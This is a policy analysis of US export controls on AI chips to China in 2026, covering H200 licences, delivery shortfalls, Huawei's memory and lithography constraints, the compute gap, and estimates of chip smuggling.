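In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which by McGuire's comparison has more than six times the processing power of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse an application, but they now judge each one on its merits if the chip is below limits on memory speed and total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The TPP limit is 21,000, and the H200 has a TPP of about 15,800.

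The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers and that the Chinese buyer screens the people who use its chips. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment. Total shipments of each chip model to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of shipments to users in the United States.

The government also collects 25% of the price through an import tariff. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) explains that the tariff works as an export fee because the chips enter the United States for testing, and that this may get around the constitutional ban on taxing exports. Where the quota already limits the number of chips, the fee takes money from Nvidia or the buyer without further reducing China's compute.

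CNAS estimated that the cap would allow about 850,000 H200s, or the equivalent of nearly 900,000 with AMD's MI325X included. That was about twice what it expected Chinese factories to make in 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, similarly estimated 787,000 to one million H200s in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). Its estimate of Chinese production was lower, so it put the ratio at four to one.

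The cap depends on past American purchases of the same chip model. American buyers have moved on to newer chips, so the cap hardly grows and works more like a one-time allowance than a yearly quota. If China held a tenth of the world total at the end of 2025, it had roughly two million H100-equivalents. An H200 has the same rated 8-bit speed as an H100, so another 900,000 H200s would have raised China's stock by 45%. At the world's growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, this would initially be worth about five months of progress.

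### Approved is not delivered

Exporters asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to Chinese buyers, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security approved more than 879,000, according to licence data in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that they included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. The Pentagon lists all three as companies with links to the Chinese military.

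The total is close to what CNAS thought the cap would permit, but the mix of chips differs. CNAS thought the cap would allow only about 40,000 H200-equivalents from AMD. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* describes records showing AMD approvals of roughly 225,000 chips for ByteDance, Tencent and Didi alone. AMD may have sold more chips in the United States than CNAS assumed. The bureau may also have approved more chips than exporters could lawfully ship, since the cap applies to shipments, not approvals.

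In February 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200 chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May about ten companies had permission to buy them, but none had received any. In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, described exports so far as "minimal" in testimony covered by The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*.

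Sales then picked up briefly. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but stopped shipping them afterwards without giving a reason. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not disclose how much of this came from the H200. IFP gives a reported price of $27,000 per chip for Chinese buyers. At that price, the quarter's sales included at most about 90,000 H200s.

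| Stage | Chips | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Exporters requested licences | 3.4 million | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Washington approved | About 880,000 | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Beijing was reportedly willing to admit | Fewer than 200,000 H200s | Reported in July 2026 |
| Nvidia sold | At most about 90,000 H200s | Quarter to 25 October 2026 |
| Several large Chinese internet companies each received | About 10,000 H200s | Months before November 2026 |
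| Still waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 H200s | November 2026 |

CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that the chips were held in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had yet to approve imports in large volumes, although Chinese technology companies wanted them. Officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could have limited numbers for training models. For running models, the government wanted companies to give priority to Chinese processors.

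Beijing has published no formal ban. According to CNAS, customs officials told shipping agents in January that H200s could not enter China, while other officials told companies to buy them only if necessary. China used customs inspections in the same way to restrict fertiliser exports in 2021. These informal limits are easy to relax in a negotiation, and they assure Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers of customers.

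McGuire argued in December 2025 that China's earlier refusal to admit the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips. The offer of the H200 that month seemed to support this, but Beijing then held back most of those too. It may have been bargaining for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Washington refused to release. It is equally plausible that Beijing accepts a shortage now to build up its own industry. China's own government imposed part of the delay by holding back the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. They equal about 30% of all the compute China had at the end of 2025, or more than three months of growth at that time.

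Chinese companies have looked for substitutes. CNA cites a Reuters report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that the American rules allow, with a combined list price above $35 billion. If a rule limits the quality of each chip, buyers can make up some of the loss by buying more chips, though they pay more for electricity and for connecting them.

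### Remote access and South-East Asia

The rules up to this point governed where chips went and who owned them. A Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a foreign data centre. Reuters reports that this rental capacity spread in Singapore and elsewhere after the US government abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025 without replacing it.

A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP of remote computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. That limit equals about 760 H100s, while a leading model needs tens of thousands. Operators cannot stay under it by dividing the chips among linked sites. If a data centre won't say who its customers are, the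 law presumes that the exporter knew they were Chinese. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt.

The rule also introduces a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain American-linked companies. It introduces the same requirement for most sales to the United Arab Emirates. Washington included the South-East Asian countries because it regards them as likely points for diverting chips to China.

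This rule cuts a part of China's supply that earlier rules left open. It applies only to new exports, so data centres abroad can keep the chips they already have, and it is too early to tell whether their Chinese customers will lose access. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that Nvidia could lose $44 billion to $62 billion of data-centre revenue in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting for the chips. If she is right, the restriction also increases the supply of chips to China's competitors.

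### How far China is behind

China's share of the AI compute sold since 2022 is about 10%, including the chips it makes itself, compared with 72% for the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports these shares, which Epoch AI derived from customs records and production data in October 2026. CNAS used figures from an older Epoch AI survey of large computing clusters, which imply that China's share was about 14% in early 2025. The two methods differ too much to prove that China's share fell, but neither suggests that China is catching up.

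Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, partly because it lacks access to foreign memory chips and chipmaking tools.

The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, with a 72% share against 10%. If the US stock has been growing 2.5-fold a year, China now has as much compute as the United States had about 26 months ago. How much of this gap the controls caused depends on how many chips China would have bought without them.

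According to McGuire, Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China before the controls. If China had kept a similar share of the world's AI compute, it would have two to two and a half times its present stock, which would mean the controls, together with Beijing's own limits, have set it back by nine to 12 months. This estimate is rough and may well be too high, because Nvidia's revenue then included sales of many chips for video games, and the enormous spending of American cloud companies after 2022 would probably have reduced China's share anyway.

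The capability gap is much smaller. The best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, calculated this lag from benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). In October, Epoch AI put the gap between open-weight and closed models in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

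Both measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones. This approximates a comparison of China with the United States because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. Neither measurement includes finished but unreleased models, so the true gap could be wider than the measured one if American laboratories hold back more than Chinese ones do.

### Why the gap in models is smaller

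Better algorithms account for part of the difference, as long as both sides can use them. Without them, a sevenfold gap in compute corresponds to a lag of 26 months. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the lowest estimate, the lag in effective compute is 12 months. If they improve 60-fold a year, the highest estimate, it is about five months. The measured lags are around five months or less, so something else must also be helping Chinese developers unless algorithms improve at close to the fastest estimated rate.

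There is good evidence that methods spread easily, and Barnett's count of innovations suggests that many can be developed with few chips. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the London institute Chatham House, attributes DeepSeek's success to better use of memory and to synthetic data (training material that other models generate). A developer who follows the leader can also skip many of the leader's failed experiments. But compute still matters. DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its greatest constraint, most recently, McGuire notes, in a technical paper of December 2025.

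The national figures also understate the computing power Chinese developers can use. They exclude chips rented in Singapore or Malaysia, and customs records do not reliably show smuggled chips. Some developers also improve their models through distillation, which means training them on the outputs of American models.

Concentrating the country's chips in one laboratory is a less convincing explanation. OpenAI alone had at least as much compute at the end of 2025 as all of China, so a single Chinese developer would have needed nearly every AI chip in the country to match it. The licence records show orders spread over many companies, including the carmaker BYD and the taxi service Didi.

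The chip shortage is easier to see in how much AI China can run than in how good its best model is, because benchmarks don't measure how many people can use a model at once. By late October an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China cost more than six million yuan ($900,000), about three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA's source. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Low prices and free models account for some of that difference, so revenue is weaker evidence of a shortage than server prices are.

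The three-month lag is therefore a poor measure of what the controls achieved. It shows that they did not keep China's best models far behind, but it doesn't measure how good those models would have been with twice as many chips, or how many more people would be using them.

### Whether to tighten or loosen the controls

McGuire's case for tight controls begins with how far Huawei trails Nvidia. When he wrote, the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and the two companies' published plans pointed to a gap of 17 times by late 2027. Even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026, a figure he considered very generous, their total computing power would be about 4% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI later made a similar estimate for 2026, and expects Huawei's share to fall to around 1% by 2028 if China cannot obtain foreign memory. China therefore has no quick way to replace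 the chips that the US withholds.

McGuire estimated that three million H200s would put China at least two to three years ahead of where it would otherwise be. By the arithmetic used here, the chips would have raised China's stock from two million to five million H100-equivalents, equal to one year of growth at 2.5-fold a year. His estimate is longer because he compares the imports with China's own slow production. Washington approved less than a third of that number of H200s, and Beijing let in only a small part.

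CNAS is more concerned with the conditions attached to the sales, which it considers almost impossible to enforce. Once chips are in China, a company can pass them to another or rent them to the military over a network. The rule relies on companies such as Alibaba to report their own customers, although Chinese law obliges them to help the security services. These doubts gained support when Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told congressional investigators that he had shared the draft security conditions with Alibaba, ByteDance and possibly others. They suggested changes, which he presented to American officials at Kessler's request. This account comes from *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority.

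Chatham House expects chip controls alone to fail, because smugglers get around them, algorithms reduce the need for chips, and a country can gain more from using AI widely than from having the best model. The small lag supports the point about algorithms, but Chinese companies are paying triple for H200 servers, so hardware must matter more than the lag suggests. Chatham House would keep the controls and add checks on who rents computing power and who can use advanced models. The November rule partly covers rentals.

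Others object that controls speed up China's efforts to become self-sufficient. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued while lobbying for H200 sales that keeping American companies out could benefit their Chinese competitors. In 2026, however, Washington offered nearly 900,000 chips, and Beijing rejected most of them so that companies would use Chinese processors. The offer did not weaken China's drive for self-sufficiency. The earlier bans may have helped to convince Beijing that American supplies were unreliable, but in that case Washington cannot undo the damage by relaxing the rules.

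*If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (Brookings, February 2026) accepts that strict controls make sense if a lead of a few years could bring one country to superintelligence first and give it a permanent advantage. Its case for loosening them depends on the view that progress had reached a plateau and leading models were becoming interchangeable, so controls would only shut American companies out of the largest chip market. AI has since advanced quickly, so the plateau did not last, and by the paper's own reasoning this strengthens the case for controls. The lost sales also matter less while Nvidia can sell everything it makes to other buyers.

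IFP calculated how much compute the United States loses when Nvidia makes new H200s for China. An H200 uses six memory stacks, while the newer B200 uses eight of the same type. If memory makers cannot increase production, making 100,000 H200s means making 75,000 fewer B200s. A B200 has about 2.3 times the processing power of an H200, so the United States loses 1.7 units of compute for every unit that China gains. This applies only to new production. IFP found little evidence that selling the 700,000 H200s Nvidia already had in stock would deprive American buyers of chips.

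The production lost to American buyers reduces the American lead by less than the 1.7 ratio suggests. An extra 100,000 H200s would have added 5% to China's stock at the end of 2025, or about 19 days of growth. The 170,000 H100-equivalents lost to American buyers were about 1.2% of the American stock, or five days of growth. Together these shrink the lead by 24 days, and four fifths of that comes from China's gain. The lost production strengthens the case against new H200s for China, but it matters less than the exports themselves.

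### What a quota gives a negotiator

A quota gives the US government more room to bargain than a ban, which it can only lift. It can raise a quota by 50,000 chips in return for something small, for one buyer and not another, and lower it again without a new law. CNAS calls the January rule a statement of current policy, because the administration can change it at any time. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July that Trump had turned export controls into a bargaining chip with China.

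Chips are hard to bargain with, however, because China keeps every chip already delivered, so lowering the quota later affects only future deliveries. A careful negotiator would release chips in small batches over a long period, so that China always had future deliveries to lose. Approving 879,000 chips in six months would have given up much of this leverage if Beijing had taken delivery.

Beijing's refusal shows that a quota gives little bargaining power when the other government is willing to go without the chips. Chinese companies were willing to pay triple for H200s, but their government decided how many could enter. By holding back imports, it kept Washington from using the supply as a reward and gave itself a concession to offer Nvidia. Washington still earned some money, but at most $600 million from a 25% fee on that quarter's $2.4 billion.

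A government that wants a deal may also hesitate to use its other controls. In June 2026 Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had held off on blacklisting DeepSeek, the memory maker ChangXin and more than 100 other companies, as the administration tried to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Frequent changes in US policy also unsettle allies. Chatham House notes that the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan, whose companies make up much of the chipmaking supply chain, need a stable US position to plan around.

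Some members of Congress don't want negotiators to decide which AI chips China can buy. In January 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would let Congress review AI chip exports as it does arms sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026). The bill would also ban Blackwell sales to China for at least two years. A president could not trade away such a ban, so Beijing would have less reason to hold out for a better offer.

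John Moolenaar, who chairs the House panel on China, suggested in July 2025 that the US allow exports of chips only slightly better than the best chip China can mass-produce. American companies could then compete with Huawei without giving China much that it lacks. The limit would depend on Chinese production rather than trade talks. But Huawei would have a reason to hide its progress, because each improvement would let American companies sell better chips in China.

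## Memory and chipmaking tools as the limit on Huawei's output

A country can respond to limits on finished chips by making its own. In December 2024 the US government restricted that option too, by controlling parts and machines that Chinese chipmakers buy abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) required licences for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), with an exception for some less advanced types. It also extended American rules to certain goods that foreign companies make with American technology. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) lists new controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and 140 additions to the government's trade blacklist. The aim was to delay China's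 advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

Most of the effect falls on Huawei, which accounts for about 80% of the AI compute that Chinese companies produce. Huawei designs the Ascend AI chips. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures most of Huawei's processors, and CXMT, the country's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, is trying to supply Huawei with high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

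### Why memory became the scarce part

HBM is made of stacked layers of ordinary memory, called DRAM. The Chinese company CXMT earned 10% of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, but foreign companies earned nearly all the revenue from HBM. China therefore has large memory factories, but none that can make HBM in volume.

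Until 2025, processors looked like the tighter limit. Blablová and Rahman (2025) reported in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that SMIC's yield, the share of its chips that work, was below 50% on its 7-nanometre process, compared with 90% at TSMC. But Huawei had also obtained more than 2.9 million TSMC-made processor dies despite the controls, according to a SemiAnalysis figure cited in The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Huawei had no comparable source of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) once its stockpile ran out, and by September 2025 *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) described HBM as the bottleneck.

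Prices a year later support these claims. Huawei raised the price of its best card, the Ascend 950DT, by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). HBM is scarce worldwide, so American policy did not cause all of this increase. But Chinese buyers on the grey market pay several times as much for HBM as buyers elsewhere, which a worldwide shortage would not explain.

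### What Chinese factories can print without EUV

Lithography prints circuits with light, and a shorter wavelength allows finer lines. SMIC's deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres. Kwang and Lee explain in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* that ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which it is not allowed to sell to China, use light of 13.5 nanometres and need fewer steps.

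SMIC can still make fine patterns by splitting each one into several coarser patterns and printing them in turn. In Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, the lithography specialist Chris Mack estimates that one EUV exposure costs about as much as three DUV exposures and less than four. Each extra exposure also has to line up with the earlier ones, which creates another chance of a defect. Designers can reduce this risk by leaving more space between features, but that makes the chips larger, so fewer fit on a wafer.

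SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half the 224 million that TSMC's process for Rubin, Nvidia's new generation of chips, can fit. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030 because both companies are improving. Density accounts for only part of Huawei's disadvantage. Nvidia's B300 has nearly seven times the rated 4-bit speed of Huawei's Ascend 950, partly because it has more silicon, draws more power and has a different design.

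The lack of EUV also holds back Chinese memory production. Morgan Stanley estimated in June that CXMT gets only a third as many bits from each wafer as Western competitors, and attributed about a third of the shortfall to CXMT's older process. Controls on chipmaking tools therefore make it harder for China to replace the memory it can no longer import.

### Where the 2026 chips come from

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 output by working out how many chips each source of memory could support.

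| Source of memory | Ascend chip | Units | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-bandwidth substitute, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Chinese HBM from CXMT and the smaller XMC | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The total is 1.5 million chips, which matches the number Huawei expects to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. The last column counts each 950 as half an H100 and each 910C as about three quarters. Its sum is slightly below Epoch AI's own total of 880,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's total is about the same amount of compute as the chips the US government approved for sale to China in early 2026.

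Nvidia will make an estimated 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent in computing power to 23 million H100s. It makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and its chips are on average six to seven times as powerful. Huawei's total output of computing power is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, and the top of Epoch AI's uncertainty range is only 6%.

If Huawei accounts for 80% of Chinese production, all Chinese makers together will add about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. China had roughly two million at the end of 2025 and would need another three million to increase its stock 2.5-fold in 2026. Without imports, it would end the year about six months behind that rate of growth.

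The amounts of smuggled memory are the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI inferred them from unusually high revenue at two companies that analysts suspect of supplying restricted HBM, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte. It describes the result as speculative. The figure for the 950PR comes from a reported plan, not a count of finished chips.

### How the stockpile postponed the effect

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM before the December 2024 controls took effect. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* calculated that these were enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, each of which needs eight stacks. This calculation assumes that no chips fail during packaging.

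Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stacks, or about 166 million gigabytes of memory. If one chip in five failed in packaging, Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 would have used about 122 million gigabytes. That would leave 45 million, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same failure rate. Using memory smuggled in 2025 saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 chips, bringing the total to the 430,000 in the table.

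Huawei's output rose in the first year after the controls. SemiAnalysis estimated that it shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000 in 2025. Huawei was using up parts it could not easily replace, so the increase did not show that the memory controls had failed.

Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign memory to run out in 2026. Production will then depend on how much memory Chinese makers can supply and smugglers can bring in. Without any foreign memory, stockpiled or new, Huawei's 2026 output would have been about 500,000 H100-equivalents instead of 880,000. The stockpile postponed the main effect of the controls by about two years. A government that restricts a durable component can expect a similar delay if buyers have time to hoard it, so it may do better to act without warning.

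### What the substitutes cost

Huawei designed the 950PR around the memory it could get. Epoch AI thinks this memory is close to LPDDR, which is cheaper than high-bandwidth memory (HBM) but delivers less data per second. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C. The lower bandwidth matters little when a model processes a user's request, because the chip does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data. It slows the chip more when the model generates the answer, because the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory again and again. Huawei therefore saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is better at generating answers.

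The 950DT is expensive for its performance. Epoch AI assumed a price of $20,000. At that price, Nvidia's B300 would offer 3.4 times as much 4-bit speed per dollar and about the same memory bandwidth per dollar. But China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) puts the September price above $37,255. Compared with that, a $40,000 B300 offers more than six times the speed per dollar and nearly twice the bandwidth per dollar. Many Chinese buyers will still pay for the 950DT because they can't legally order a B300.

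Huawei has also made its processor dies smaller. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, many of them reportedly from TSMC, while the 950 has two of about 400. Smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly over a wafer, then

share of good dies = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres with a yield of 70%. At the same defect density, 18% of 665-millimetre dies would work and 35% of 400-millimetre dies. Huawei would get twice as much usable silicon from each wafer, but each finished chip would have 40% less of it.

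To make up for weaker chips, Huawei connects more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, and its newer SuperPoD links up to 8,192, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks. The Indian Express' *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* reports that Huawei has shipped more than 1,000 linked systems to over 370 customers. In Nvidia's rack, every chip can exchange data with every other at full speed. Huawei cannot manage this with 8,192 chips, so data travelling between distant chips shares connections and may be delayed. Large systems also use more power and have more parts that can fail.

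How well such a system works depends on software, where Huawei is also behind. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips. Huawei's software may improve as the chip shortage pushes more Chinese developers to use it. Epoch AI thinks linked systems could make up part of the hardware gap, but Huawei has not published the measurements needed to tell how much.

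Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack processor circuits in two layers, a technique it calls LogicFolding. This fits more transistors into each square millimetre of chip area without finer lithography. Huawei's Mate 90 Pro Max phone, launched on 1 October, has a chip made this way, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), a Russian news report. Huawei says stacking raised transistor density by 54%.

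AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips because they are larger and hotter. Both layers have to work, so if 70% of phone dies work, about half of stacked pairs would. For dies of 800 square millimetres, only about 1% of pairs would work. Huawei plans its first stacked Ascend for 2030, two years after Nvidia's Feynman generation, which will reportedly combine stacking with a much denser process.

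US controls do little to stop this plan at its present stage. They cover some of the tools that make the vertical connections, but not most of the machines that align and bond the layers. Besi, a leading maker of bonding machines, earned 45% of its revenue in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. Chinese memory makers also use bonding machines, so the increase may not be due to Huawei.

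### The forecasts to 2028 and 2030

For later years, Epoch AI first estimates what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM. It uses SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT will increase its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. It also assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% to 65% as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. On these assumptions, Huawei would make just under one million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output.

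In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, and its chips provide 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte of memory. Together, these advantages make its output of compute nearly 200 times as large as Huawei's. By 2028 the memory advantage falls to 11 times, but the advantage in compute per gigabyte rises to nine times, so the overall gap is about 100 times. Weak processors then limit Huawei almost as much as scarce memory does.

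Epoch AI then estimated what would happen if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as its Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028. It considers smuggling on this scale, which would cost more than $40 billion, implausible. Huawei's output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, only 11% of Nvidia's. With 11 times its domestic supply, Huawei would have roughly as much memory as Nvidia, but it would get only a ninth as much compute from each gigabyte. Even 11% may be too high, because the estimate assumes that SMIC could make enough processors to go with the extra memory.

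The outlook for 2030 is much less certain. In an optimistic scenario, China's memory makers process two million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, which would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. This is less than Nvidia's output in 2026, but Huawei's production would have grown about fourfold each year after 2028. That is faster than Nvidia's is growing now, so the controls would no longer be widening the gap.

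### Recent progress in memory and lithography

Sources quoted by The Standard in October said CXMT was about to start limited production of HBM3E, an advanced type of HBM. Only 20% to 30% of its output meets specifications, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and in tests the memory performed more like the previous generation. At a 25% yield, CXMT has to start making nearly three times as many stacks as SK Hynix for each one it can sell.

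Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that CXMT is building an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai and plans to expand production in 2027. It found no confirmed production at XMC, the other Chinese source of HBM that Epoch AI identifies. The estimate that Chinese HBM would support 240,000 of Huawei's chips in 2026 now looks high.

Progress in lithography has been slower. Shanghai Aishengna has delivered China's first five immersion DUV machines, which chip factories are now testing, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compares China's output of five machines a year with ASML's 130. If the Chinese machines prove reliable, they could protect SMIC against a wider ban on DUV equipment but would not give it EUV.

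China has also built EUV prototypes. The start-up Langdao Silex recently presented an EUV light source and promised a commercial version within three to five years. Its reported performance is far below what a factory needs. The specialists interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them thinks the announcements may be meant partly to persuade the US and its allies that export controls are pointless.

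### The case that the forecast is too low

Outsiders have underestimated Huawei before. In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman cited a reported target of 400,000 Ascend chips for that year, half of what Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made. Foreign dies and memory made much of that production possible. Huawei can use the known stockpile only once, but it may have other stocks or suppliers that analysts have not found.

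A stronger objection is that the 1% forecast for 2028 leaves out substitute memory, which goes into half of the chips Huawei will make in 2026. Huawei has published no plans to keep using such memory, but it could do so if HBM stays scarce. It is also unclear whether the 950PR's memory is HBM. Huawei calls it a form of HBM, and Tom's Hardware counts it as HBM. Epoch AI disagrees because the memory has low bandwidth and, in a picture said to show the chip, sits too far from the processor. If Huawei's description is right, China may already have much more HBM than Epoch AI assumes.

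CXMT could also make more HBM than forecast. It earned 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, so it can afford new factories. It could also shift more of its production to HBM, which takes up only a fifth of its DRAM wafers in the 2028 forecast. If the Chinese government doubled that share and gave all the HBM to Huawei, Huawei's output would roughly triple, to three million H100-equivalents. Another 1.5 million chips with substitute memory, each as fast as an H100, would bring the total to 4.5 million.

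Huawei would need about three times as many processors as in 2026 to do this. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's own new factories to rival SMIC's capacity by 2026, which makes such growth conceivable. Huawei says its next chip, the Ascend 960, is nine months ahead of schedule and will be ready in early 2027, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026).

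Morgan Stanley expects China to meet 70% of its own demand for AI chips by 2030, up from 42% in 2025. This forecast and Epoch AI's, which sounds less optimistic, could both be right, because a country with a small supply of chips can make most of them itself and still have far fewer than the United States.

Even 4.5 million H100-equivalents would be less than 5% of Nvidia's 2028 output, so Epoch AI's conclusion that Huawei will stay far behind seems safe. The size of the delay is less certain. If China relied entirely on its own chips and had 4.5 times as many as forecast, the delay would be about 20 months shorter, assuming 2.5-fold annual growth.

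## Smuggled and rented chips: how much got past the controls

Chinese developers get around the limits on American chips in two ways. Smugglers buy chips in countries where the sale is legal and move them into China, a practice called diversion. Chinese companies rent chips abroad, mostly in South-East Asia, which was generally legal until the American rule of November 2026.

A smuggled chip adds to China's stock for as long as it runs, although Nvidia will not service it. China loses rented compute when the data centre's owner ends the contract, so a government that has let rentals grow for years can still cut them off.

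### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is the most detailed public estimate of smuggling. It covers chips that physically reached China by the end of 2025 and leaves out rentals. Every smuggled chip has to leave a legal supply chain and then reach a user in China, so Epoch AI made two estimates of the total, one from each end of that route.

At the export end, it listed the cases that prosecutors and journalists had made public. They involve about 157,000 chips with the computing power of about 282,000 H100s, and two cases account for nearly 90% of that computing power. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Super Micro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company in South-East Asia that passed most of them on to China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips.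 Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies diverting any.

Some of these chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI counts between half and all of the Super Micro servers, gives less weight to the Megaspeed figure because it comes from the press, and takes off roughly another 20% for false or exaggerated allegations. A rough calculation using three quarters of the Super Micro servers and half of Megaspeed's missing chips leaves about 150,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI then assumes investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of all diverted chips, and multiplying by four brings the rough total to 610,000. Epoch AI repeated the calculation many times with values drawn at random from each range, and got a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

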